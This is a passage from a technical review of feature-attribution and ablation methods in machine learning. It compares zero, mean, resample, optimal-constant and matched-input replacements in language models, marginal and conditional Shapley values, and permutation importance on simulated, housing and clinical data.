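2. Among the draws in which A equals a particular value a, the expected loss is g(a), because the examples in these draws are no different from any others.
3. The overall expected loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*).

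This covers zero, mean and resample ablation, and would also cover uniform draws, but not matched inputs or added noise, because those replacements can retain information about the example.

If the rest of the network is linear and L is the squared difference, the optimal constant is the mean. With a nonlinear network, the mean can be a bad choice. Suppose a unit's activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs its square. The output is 1 either way, so the unit's score should be zero. Resampling gives that score, and so does the optimal constant, which can be 1 or −1. But replacing the activation with its mean, 0, changes every output from 1 to 0.

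The optimal constant has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. This finds a good constant, but not necessarily the best one.

### A test on GPT-2-small

Li and Janson compared six replacements on unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John are at a shop and Mary hands over an apple, GPT-2-small correctly predicts "John" as the recipient. For the matched inputs, they swapped the names for random other names. They replaced each of the 156 heads and blocks in turn and measured the loss gap.

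| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Average gap | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the optimal constant caused about a ninth of the loss that zeroing did and about a third of the loss that inserting the mean did. None of these three replacements contains information about the individual example, so the excess loss from zeroing and from the mean comes from false information. Components were zeroed only after the first position in the text, which is where GPT-2 has its huge activations. Zeroing that position as well might have made the contrast larger.

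The optimal constant's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched inputs. This agreement supports the optimal constant only to the extent that matched inputs are a good standard, and Li and Janson argue that matched inputs can insert false information. Their results fit this view. The two gaps were similar for the median component, but the average gap was more than eight times as large for matched inputs, so a few components must account for most of the difference. These may be the components that carry the names, because inserting another sentence's name points the model to the wrong answer.

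*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found that the choice of replacement made a difference on the same task. The test ranked heads by the effect of replacing each one separately, in order to find backup heads, which take over when others fail. The probability that a backup head ranked above a non-backup head was 0.60 for zeroing, 0.75 for the mean, 0.69 for resampling, and 0.70 for random values with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. Guessing would give 0.5, so zeroing was of little use here.

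The choice of replacement matters less for finding components with very large effects. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), zeroing activations, replacing them with their mean and swapping them between inputs all ranked the same component of GPT-2-small first in a test of factual knowledge. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads that matter for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 41%, and replacing their outputs with the mean lowered it by 36%.

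### When to use each replacement

Zeroing is appropriate for testing what happens when a component is removed. Engineers who want a smaller model, for instance, need to know the effect of deleting a head together with any constant it supplies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zero ablation on these grounds, as a deliberately aggressive test of whether a model needs a group of heads. Zero is also a good choice if the network was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that later layers learn to work without them. But Li and Janson warn that dropout tends to spread a network's computations over many components, which makes the network harder to analyse.

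Removing any component may damage a network, so a control is useful. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the components that seemed important for a task and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing equally many random components of the same types. They also zeroed components selected for other tasks. With one selection method, zeroing a task's own components reduced accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing those of other tasks. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

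Mean ablation removes the variation in a component's output between examples but keeps the average, and it needs only one extra run per component and example. The result depends on the dataset used for the mean. If a head encodes that a sentence is about names, and every sentence in the dataset is about names, the mean preserves that information and the head may appear unimportant. Using a mean over ordinary text would reveal the head's effect.

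The mean activation may also have no sensible interpretation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares averaging activations to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not give the vector for "mediocre". The study used mean ablation to disrupt a model's assessment of its own answers, without assuming that the mean represented moderate confidence.

Resampling inserts only activations that the component produces, so it avoids meaningless averages. It is a strict test, because a component passes only if the network works with any of its normal activations. This is useful for checking claims that a component is irrelevant, but resampling can exaggerate the importance of a relevant one, as in the two-class example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests proposed circuits, small sets of components meant to explain a behaviour,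 by replacing the activations of everything outside them. In early results, resampling was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers used mean ablation and argued that this made their test only moderately less faithful.

An analyst can choose how much noise to add to the activations, but noise leaves some of the original information in place. Researchers have used it to study where models store facts. They add noise to the representation of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

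Li and Janson compared noise with a fitted constant in GPT-2-XL. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%. With the constant, restoring one group of five attention layers recovered 43% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no such group recovered more than 20%. The results with the constant therefore show more clearly which layers matter, although nobody knows where the facts are actually stored.

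Matched inputs are best for precise questions. Changing only the names in a sentence tests how a model handles names and leaves its handling of grammar mostly intact. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate important parts of language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) add that matched inputs give each component only values it could really produce. They also note that the matched input partly defines the task. For example, if a random name replaces the correct one, the test measures whether the model prefers the correct name to a random one.

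Well-matched sentences are not always available. In "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" moves every later word one position. Swapping activations position by position would replace the activation for "city" in the first sentence with the one for "a" in the second. Li and Janson expect this problem to grow as researchers move from artificial sentences to ordinary text.

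In *MIB*, circuits found with matched inputs usually did better than those found with means or fitted constants. For the name task in GPT-2, a fast gradient-based approximation found circuits whose average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 with matched inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with fitted constants. But the benchmark also used matched inputs to measure this distance, which favours circuits found in the same way. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, which resembles what Covert and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

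The benchmark includes one model with a known circuit, which allows a fairer comparison. In that model, the probability that the same method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it was 0.78 with means, 0.77 with fitted constants and 0.73 with matched inputs. Matched inputs no longer had an advantage, although this is only one model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a related problem with gradient-based methods. Several did well when the test swapped activations between inputs but much worse when it set them to zero.

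An optimal constant gives the lowest loss of any replacement that ignores the example, and it does not require matched sentences. Its main drawback is the computation needed to fit each component separately. Mueller and colleagues found the full method impractical for large models and used a version that requires less computation.

Another objection is that a fitted constant may hide a real dependence. Suppose two units always have the same activation, between 0 and 1. The network outputs the first unit's activation unless it is above 2, in which case it outputs the second's. Replacing the first unit's activation with the constant 3 makes the network switch to the second, so the output stays the same. The optimal loss is therefore zero, even though the network relies on the first unit for every real input. Inserting the mean, 0.5, would reveal the dependence.

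Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused copies of a mechanism would waste the network's capacity. An analyst can look for such cases by checking whether the constant lies within the range of the component's real activations and whether inserting the mean activation instead gives a very different score.

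The risk grows when an analyst fits constants for many components at once, because the constants have more ways to compensate together for what is missing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fitted constants for everything outside a circuit so that the circuit's predictions would match the full model's as closely as possible. This improved the match for some circuits that complete the documentation of computer code. On the task with names, large differences from the full model remained, so fitted constants do not make every circuit appear accurate.

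## Whether a score should describe the network or the data

Researchers would disagree about what should replace a feature's values even if every network extrapolated perfectly, as the linear function f(x) = x1 does. Their disagreement therefore goes beyond the objection that shuffling forces a network to extrapolate.

Take an example with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, again with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. Its Shapley values depend on u(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known:

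| Known features | u with marginal draws | u with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not, because only conditional draws use x2 to predict x1. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- Marginal: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 for x1, and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 for x2.
- Conditional: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 for x1, and ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 for x2.

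With conditional replacement, x2 gets almost half the credit for a prediction that does not use it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this a defect. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where all ten features received credit although the model used only three.

The Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero for a feature that contributes nothing to u, but not for one that contributes nothing to f. Under conditional replacement, revealing x2 before any other feature raises u from 0 to 0.9, so x2 contributes to u.

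### Setting an input is an intervention

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the main argument for marginal replacement. It distinguishes the real features of a person or object from the numbers an analyst enters into the network. The two are normally equal, but the analyst can enter a different number without changing the person or object.

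If we select people who weigh 45 kilograms, most of them will be short. If we instead type 45 into the weight field of a randomly chosen person's record, the height in that record stays the same. Causal inference uses different notation for the two cases. E[Y | X1 = x1] is the average of Y among examples in which X1 happens to be x1, and E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] is the average after someone sets X1 to x1.

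The argument has four steps:

1. The network's inputs cause its output, so measuring the effect of the inputs in S means setting them to the example's values, x_S.
2. Setting an input cuts its link to the person's real feature, and therefore also its statistical link to the other inputs.
3. The other inputs still match the real features of a randomly chosen person, so their joint distribution does not change.
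4. The expected output is therefore E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where X_rest is drawn without regard to x_S.

The intervention requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, such as whether height affects weight. It leaves the links among the features in X_rest intact, so their replacement values should all come from the same person rather than being shuffled separately for each feature.

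The argument changed how researchers saw SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. In 2017 its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined u(S) with conditional draws but used marginal draws as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal draws gave the right quantity and that attempts to make the approximation more conditional were misguided.

Researchers haven't settled on one version. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version has become dominant, and SHAP's original authors now favour it for its causal interpretation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as standard.

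### The case for realistic combinations

A bank that manages credit risk may not care how its network responds to combinations of features that no customer has. It may care more about how much each piece of information about a real customer should change its forecast. If the bank knows only that x2 = 1, the best forecast of the network's output is 0.9. Conditional replacement gives this value, but marginal replacement leaves the forecast at 0.

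In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) apply conditional replacement to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional replacement lowered it most under marginal replacement. They trust the conditional result more because their method came closer to the true Shapley values in simulations.

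However, they defined the true values as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues tested linear functions and took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct score, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value. In both studies the definition largely determined which method would do better, so neither study is good evidence for its definition.

Aas and colleagues also write that giving credit to a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". But their formula for linear models gives x2 a score of 0.45 in the example above.

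The scientific case is that many different networks can describe the same data equally well. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that conditional scores are identical for any two models that give the same outputs on all realistic inputs, while marginal scores may differ. Suppose a second network computes g = ½x1 + ½x2. Its outputs typically differ from those of f by only about 0.22. For the example (1, 1), the scores are:

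| Network | Marginal scores of x1 and x2 | Conditional scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| g = ½x1 + ½x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A scientist studying the data may regard the difference between f and g as an accident of training, but an engineer checking what a network does with its inputs needs the scores to reveal it. Scores based on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated, because someone can change a network's behaviour on such inputs without changing its predictions on real data.

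If a model predicts the true probability of each label, the conditional u(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S. The scores then describe how informative the features are. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that used people's consumption of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores.

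The two kinds of replacement can give the same feature scores with opposite signs. Frye and colleagues suggest a case in which sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers mortality among equally sick patients. Suppose a network computes risk as severity − 0.2 · treatment, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. For a patient with both features equal to 1, the marginal scores are 1 for severity and −0.2 for treatment, while the conditional scores are 0.46 and 0.34.

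The negative score correctly shows that the network lowers its risk estimate for patients who receive more treatment. The other score is positive because intensive treatment is a sign of severe illness. An insurer who knew only that treatment was 1 would be right to raise the expected risk from 0 to 0.7, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the positive score that treatment raises the network's estimate.

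### Credit for a feature the network never receives

In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) imagine the function f = x1 in two settings. In a court, x1 is whether a convict has reoffended before, x2 is race, and the output predicts reoffending. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity, and the output predicts a heart attack. They argue that the convict's explanation should give race no credit, since the model does not use it, but that the patient's should give obesity some credit, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

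The hospital example requires more than a correlation. If stress caused both the obesity and the high heart rate, the conditional score would be the same, but losing weight might not help. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but use statistical ones because the causal ones are often unknown.

The court example is also open to dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a positive score for an unused feature could lead an auditor to believe that the model is sensitive to it. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, consider such scores useful for detecting redlining, in which a model disadvantages a protected group through other features, such as neighbourhood. The scores can be used this way even if the protected feature was not in the training data.

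Both concerns are valid, because a conditional score does not distinguish direct use from use through a proxy. In the table for f and g, the conditional score of x2 is 0.45 when the network ignores it and 0.5 when the network uses both features equally. An auditor can compare this with the marginal score, which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Leaving x2 out of the analysis of f raises the score of x1 from 0.55 to 1, although the network and the prediction are the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports this effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the analysis but not to the model, it received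 credit, and the scores of the other features fell.

### A used feature with a score of zero

When the analyst removes one feature at a time and measures the loss, conditional replacement can fail to credit a feature that the network uses. This happens because a feature with an exact copy always scores zero. For example, if x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the network computes g = ½x1 + ½x2, which predicts the label perfectly, both features score zero.

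The network uses both features. Its output is 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0). Shuffling either feature alone raises the mean squared error by 0.5, and shuffling them together raises it by 2.

The zeros correctly indicate that neither feature adds information once the other is known. But they do not show that the network ignores x1, and its predictions could still change if the sensor for x1 failed.

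### Loans and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and illustrate this with two applications.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced as many as ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which gave credit to features with little or no effect on the model's output.

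This result follows from the design of the test. In a logistic regression, the log odds of default are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. No other ranking could lower the log odds faster. The experiment therefore shows that marginal scores are right for this purpose, but not that they are better in general.

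It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, but someone who earns more may also pay off debts. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the wider system in which people act. For the wider system, the replacement values should come from the distribution that would result if the person changed the feature. This requires a causal model of the world, which neither marginal nor ordinary conditional draws provide.

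The second application used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to select only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the conditional scores were also non-zero for genes that the lasso had left out in favour of correlated ones.

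Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights more evenly over correlated features, had about the same effect with marginal scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This suggests that scientists who want to share credit among correlated features can sometimes do so during training instead.

Chen and colleagues call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and recommend marginal scores for most explanations of AI systems. Michiels and colleagues object to the second label because conditional scores also depend on the model. These scores are computed by averaging the model's outputs, so they will reflect any false relation it has learned.

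*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more sceptical, arguing that these scores generally fail to serve their intended purpose. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in the right context. Watson agrees, describing each distribution as "the right answer to a different question".

### What a score of zero can mean

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make the differences precise by asking what must be true for a feature to count as irrelevant. The table lists five meanings of "irrelevant" and a suitable test for each.

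| Kind of irrelevance | What must be true | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The network's output never changes with the feature | Squared change in output after shuffling |
| Marginal | The feature alone carries no information about the label | Mutual information with the label |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information once the others are known | Knockoffs |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given type is equally accurate without the feature | Retraining without the feature |
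| Causal | Changing the feature in the world would not change the outcome | Randomised experiment |

A feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another:

- For f = x1, the correlated feature x2 is functionally irrelevant, but it is informative about the label on its own.
- An exact copy of another feature is conditionally irrelevant, but the network may use it.
- If the label is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads, each coin is marginally irrelevant, but together they determine the label.
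- If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, it is conditionally irrelevant once blood pressure is known, but it still has a causal effect.
- If x2 is the square of x1 and the label equals x2, then x2 adds no information to x1. But a linear model needs x2, because it cannot square x1 itself.

The same distinctions apply to fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. If x2 were protected, f = x1 would violate demographic parity because its output has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. A marginal Shapley value of zero for x2 is therefore not evidence of demographic parity.

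Some zero scores result from cancellation. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal, and the network computes f = x1 · (1 + x2). For the example (1, −2), revealing x1 first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, while revealing it after x2 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0, although x1 affects the output in both orders. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often this happens in practice.

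They also compared methods on simulated data with pairs of nearly identical features, both of which influenced the label. Shuffling gave high scores to both features in each pair, while retraining without one feature at a time gave them all low scores. They shuffled the inputs of the function that generated the data, not those of a fitted network, so extrapolation errors cannot explain the difference.

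### Attempts to avoid the choice

Mase and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by using only people who are actually in the dataset. Their method, cohort Shapley, has three steps:

1. For each feature, decide which people are similar to the person whose prediction needs explaining.
2. For each subset S of features, average the network's predictions over everyone who is similar on all the features in S.
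3. Use these averages as u(S) and compute the Shapley values.

Suppose a dataset contains four people with the features (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the network outputs x1. To explain the prediction for the first person, we count others as similar on a feature if they have the same value for it. The average prediction is 1/2 over all four people, 1 over those with x1 = 1, and 2/3 over those with x2 = 1. The Shapley values are therefore 5/12 for x1 and 1/12 for x2. The network doesn't use x2, but x2 still gets credit because selecting similar people is a form of conditioning.

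The scores also depend on how the analyst defines similarity. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if people must match exactly and every value in the data is unique, revealing any feature leaves only the person in question, so all features get the same score whatever the network does. Mase and colleagues let experts choose a range within which values count as similar, but a narrow range can leave too few people for a reliable average.

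*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the network's output by the probability density of the input. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if neither the output nor the density changes with it. But the scores add up to a difference in this product, which is harder to interpret than a difference in predictions.

Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional score but split it into two parts. When an analyst reveals a feature, the direct part is the change in expected output from setting that input while the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change from updating that distribution. For f = x1 and the example (1, 1), the parts are:

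| Feature | Direct part | Indirect part | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The split shows that all of x2's credit comes from its correlation with x1. But x1's direct part is 0.55, below its marginal score of 1, because revealing x2 first already accounts for most of the output.

Chen and colleagues suggest describing the data with independent features, for which marginal and conditional scores are equal, but there may be several ways to do this. One is to keep x1 and replace x2 with the part of it that x1 does not predict, x2 − 0.9 · x1. The scores for the example are 1 for x1 and 0 for the remainder. Another is to keep x2 and replace x1 with x1 − 0.9 · x2, which gives 0.9 for x2 and 0.1 for the remainder. The network and the example are the same in both cases, so the analyst still has to decide whether x1 or x2 gets credit for the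 information the two features share.

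## How far extrapolation distorts the scores of input features

To measure how far extrapolation distorts a score, researchers need data for which they know the correct score. They usually generate the labels from a formula, train a model on them and compare the model's feature scores with those implied by the formula. But the correct scores depend on whether the aim is to describe the function or the data. Partly for this reason, two studies of the same simulation reached different conclusions about neural networks.

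### A simulation with ten features

Hooker and Mentch generated labels from ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0 · x6 + 0.5 · x7 + 0.8 · x8 + 1.2 · x9 + 1.5 · x10 + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that a Gaussian copula linked x1 and x2 with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. A linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units were trained on 2,000 examples. Each feature was then shuffled to get its score. The scores were ranked from 1 (lowest) to 10, and the ranks were averaged over repeated simulations.

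In a linear model, a feature with coefficient β should score 2β² times its variance, so its score here should be β²/6. The first five features should therefore all score 0.167, below x9 at 0.24 and x10 at 0.375, regardless of the correlation. All three models produced this order when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still did, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and frequently above x9.

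Larger samples reduced the distortion but did not always remove it. Hooker and Mentch varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 in a variant of the simulation where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4. At low correlations, the excess over 4 disappeared in larger samples. At high correlations, it shrank, but the average rank never fell below 5.

Forests and networks make different errors when they extrapolate. A decision tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average label of the training examples in each one. Shuffling may move an example into an empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low. The rectangle covering that corner must also contain training examples, which may have high x1 or low x2. If they have low x2, the prediction follows x2 even if the label depends only on x1. Hooker and Mentch showed this with 200 examples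 whose label was x1 plus noise. The forest's predictions followed x1 where there was data, but in the empty corners they also changed with x2, which inflated x2's importance score.

Part of the forest's error comes from how the trees fit correlated features, not from empty corners. When x1 and x2 rise and fall together, they act almost like a single feature with a coefficient of 2. The trees split on this pair more often and fit its effect more completely than the effects of other features, especially near the ends of the range.

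Networks extrapolate less consistently, and those trained on the same kind of data disagree most where data are scarce. Extrapolation errors raise the score even if they average zero, because squared errors can't cancel. If predictions for shuffled examples are off by a random amount with variance s², the expected score rises by about s². For x1 to overtake x9, s² would have to exceed 0.24 − 0.167 = 0.073, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.27, more than a quarter of the standard deviation of the labels. x1 should be tied with x3, x4 and x5, so any extra extrapolation error would be enough to put it above them.

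### A rerun with a different result

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* later repeated the simulation with the same formula, sample size and model types. At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling again inflated the forest's scores for x1 and x2, but the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent features.

The two studies compare scores with different reference values. Hooker and Mentch use the coefficients, which amounts to using the effect of shuffling a feature's values in the true function. Borgonovo and colleagues use conditional total effects, which measure how much the output still varies with a feature when all the others are known. For a model that predicts perfectly, replacing a feature with a draw from its distribution given the other features raises the squared error by twice the total effect.

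| Standard | x1 and x2 | x3, x4 and x5 | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Conditional total effects, doubled | 0.033 | about 0.17 | about 0.04 |

x1 ranks below x7 by the second standard, although x1's coefficient is twice as large. If a network gives x1 a score of 0.167, that score is exactly right by the first standard but five times too high by the second. The same is true of the linear model's score, even though that model extrapolates almost perfectly here. A score above the conditional value is therefore not by itself evidence of extrapolation errors.

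Hooker and Mentch recommend remedies that also fall short of their own standard. On samples of 200, conditional draws and several kinds of retraining all lowered the ranks of x1 and x2 when the two were correlated. Hooker and Mentch point out that dividing each score by the part of that feature's variance that the other features leave unexplained would correct for this. This recovers the squared coefficient, but it is exact only for linear models.

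The studies describe similar scores differently because they use different standards, but this doesn't explain why one network's ranks rose while the other's scores hardly moved. Part of the reason may be that ranks can magnify small differences in scores. If x1 and x2 score even 1% higher each time than the three features they would otherwise tie with, their average rank rises from 6 to 7.5, while a plot of the scores would show almost no change. Such a small difference can't explain why a network would rank them above x9, but Hooker and Mentch report that ranking for forests and networks together, so it may apply mainly to the forests.

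Training may account for the rest. The first study used the nnet package in R, and the second used MATLAB's fitnet function. The second network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise. It had therefore learned the function almost perfectly where it had data, and it evidently continued the same line into the corners without data. Another network could fit the data equally well and predict different values there. Neither result shows how a given network behaves, but an analyst can measure how unstable its scores are by training several copies from different random starts and shuffling the same feature in each.

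Borgonovo and colleagues also tested the restricted methods described earlier. After their transformation to a normal scale, shuffled residuals and knockoffs gave scores close to the conditional values for the network and the linear model, while the forest's scores varied more. The index based on squared slopes gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, which contradicts the conditional standard but matches the coefficients.

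### House prices in Boston

A formula with only sums is an easy case for extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues also used a dataset of house prices in the Boston area, with 506 records and 13 features. They trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, a network with two layers of seven units, and a random forest. The models explained about 92%, 85% and 80% of the variance in prices on held-out data, respectively.

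Although the regression predicted best, it also extrapolated worst. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only 84, the variance of the prices. With restricted residuals, the score of ZN fell to 0.72, and the score of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. The regression probably extrapolates badly because it uses products of features. Shuffling one feature creates products far larger or smaller than any in the data, and the regression multiplies them by coefficients fitted to the original products.

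Shapley values with marginal replacement had the same problem. House 63 had a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), but the property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was about −1,000, or minus a million dollars.

The paper describes the overall impact of extrapolation on the network as low, yet it reports that ordinary shuffling gave RAD, a measure of access to highways, a score about 300% higher than restricted residuals did and about 200% higher than knockoffs did. These statements are compatible if "low" refers to the ranking, since every method put RAD and the tax rate at the top, followed by the number of rooms and the share of poorer residents.

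An increase of 300% can have causes other than extrapolation. For a linear function, shuffling gives four times the score of a conditional draw when the other features explain 75% of a feature's variance, even if every prediction is correct. RAD and the tax rate are closely related, so much of the gap may reflect the information they share. For ZN in the regression, the ratio is about 300 to 1, and the other features would have to explain 99.7% of its variance to produce it in the same way.

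The restricted scores are not a reliable reference in this dataset either. In the regression, ZN scored 0.72 with restricted residuals and 54 with knockoffs. In theory, the two scores should be equal under a Gaussian copula, so at least one of the methods must have generated poor replacements. Comparing the model's predictions before and after shuffling is a more direct check. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for ZN and found that ordinary shuffling produced a heavy tail of extreme predictions, which largely disappeared with restricted residuals. Analysts who know which outputs are impossible, such as negative prices, can do this check without a second model.

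### Time series

In time series, a replacement value can conflict with earlier values of the same feature as well as with other features. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared three scores on simulated series with three features each. The first replaced an observation with uniform noise, and the second with a random value of the same feature from the data (a bootstrap draw). The third, their own method FIT, used a generator to produce plausible values.

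They simulated three kinds of data:

- In the spike data, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature. Spikes in the other two features are irrelevant.
- In the state data, a hidden state determines the average of each feature and which feature influences the label.
- The switching data are similar, but the values also follow smooth patterns over time that depend on the state.

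The important observations were known in each case. AUROC is the probability that an important observation scores higher than an unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises how many of the highest-scoring observations are important.

| Data and measure | Uniform | Bootstrap | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, AUROC | 0.538 | 0.554 | 0.798 |
| Switching, AUROC | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.720 |
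| Spike, AUROC | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.968 |
| State, AUPRC | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.171 |
| Switching, AUPRC | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.159 |
| Spike, AUPRC | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.866 |

FIT's lead on the state and switching data looks like strong evidence for realistic replacements, but FIT also measures something different. The other two scores record how much the output changes when one observation is replaced. FIT works in three steps:

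1. Measure how far the prediction moved between the previous time step and the current one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. Reveal only the observation under study, fill in the other current values with draws from the generator, and average the predictions.
3. Subtract the divergence that remains between this average and the full prediction.

FIT can score an observation above zero only if the prediction has just changed. In the state and switching data, an observation counts as important only when the state changes, so this definition suits FIT. A method that correctly reports that the network uses a feature throughout a state loses marks for every time step after the first.

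Only the comparison of uniform and bootstrap draws isolates the effect of the replacement. The gain in AUROC is 0.016 on the state data and 0.081 on the switching data, and both methods stay fairly close to guessing. The small gain on the state data is not surprising. Features within a state have correlations of at most about 0.01, so a bootstrap draw rarely creates a strange combination unless it comes from the other state.

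Results on the spike data depend heavily on the measure. Each example has 80 time steps and three features, and at most one of these 240 observations is important. LIME, which fits a linear model around each example, had an AUROC of 0.926 but an AUPRC of only 0.010. By AUPRC, which is more informative when so few observations matter, bootstrap draws ranked first, uniform noise second and FIT third. The three features are independent in these data, so the generator had no links between them to use.

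Tonekaboni and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring observations with the previous value carried forward, and measured how far the network's own AUROC fell. On the state data it fell by 0.264 with uniform draws, 0.504 with bootstrap draws and 0.71 with FIT, so bootstrap draws did clearly better than uniform ones. But carrying a value forward changes the input most where the series has just jumped, which again favours a score that responds to sudden changes.

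The ranking of uniform and bootstrap draws reversed on real intensive care records. For a network that predicted death within 48 hours, removing the 50 highest-scoring observations per patient lowered the AUROC by 0.095 with uniform draws, 0.068 with bootstrap draws and 0.133 with FIT. The gap between uniform and bootstrap draws is within the reported uncertainty. For a network that predicted treatments, the falls were 0.058, 0.025 and 0.050 respectively, so uniform draws did better than both alternatives. This may be because extreme measurements matter most for these predictions and uniform draws test extremes more often. A more realistic distribution for a single feature did not reliably produce better scores.

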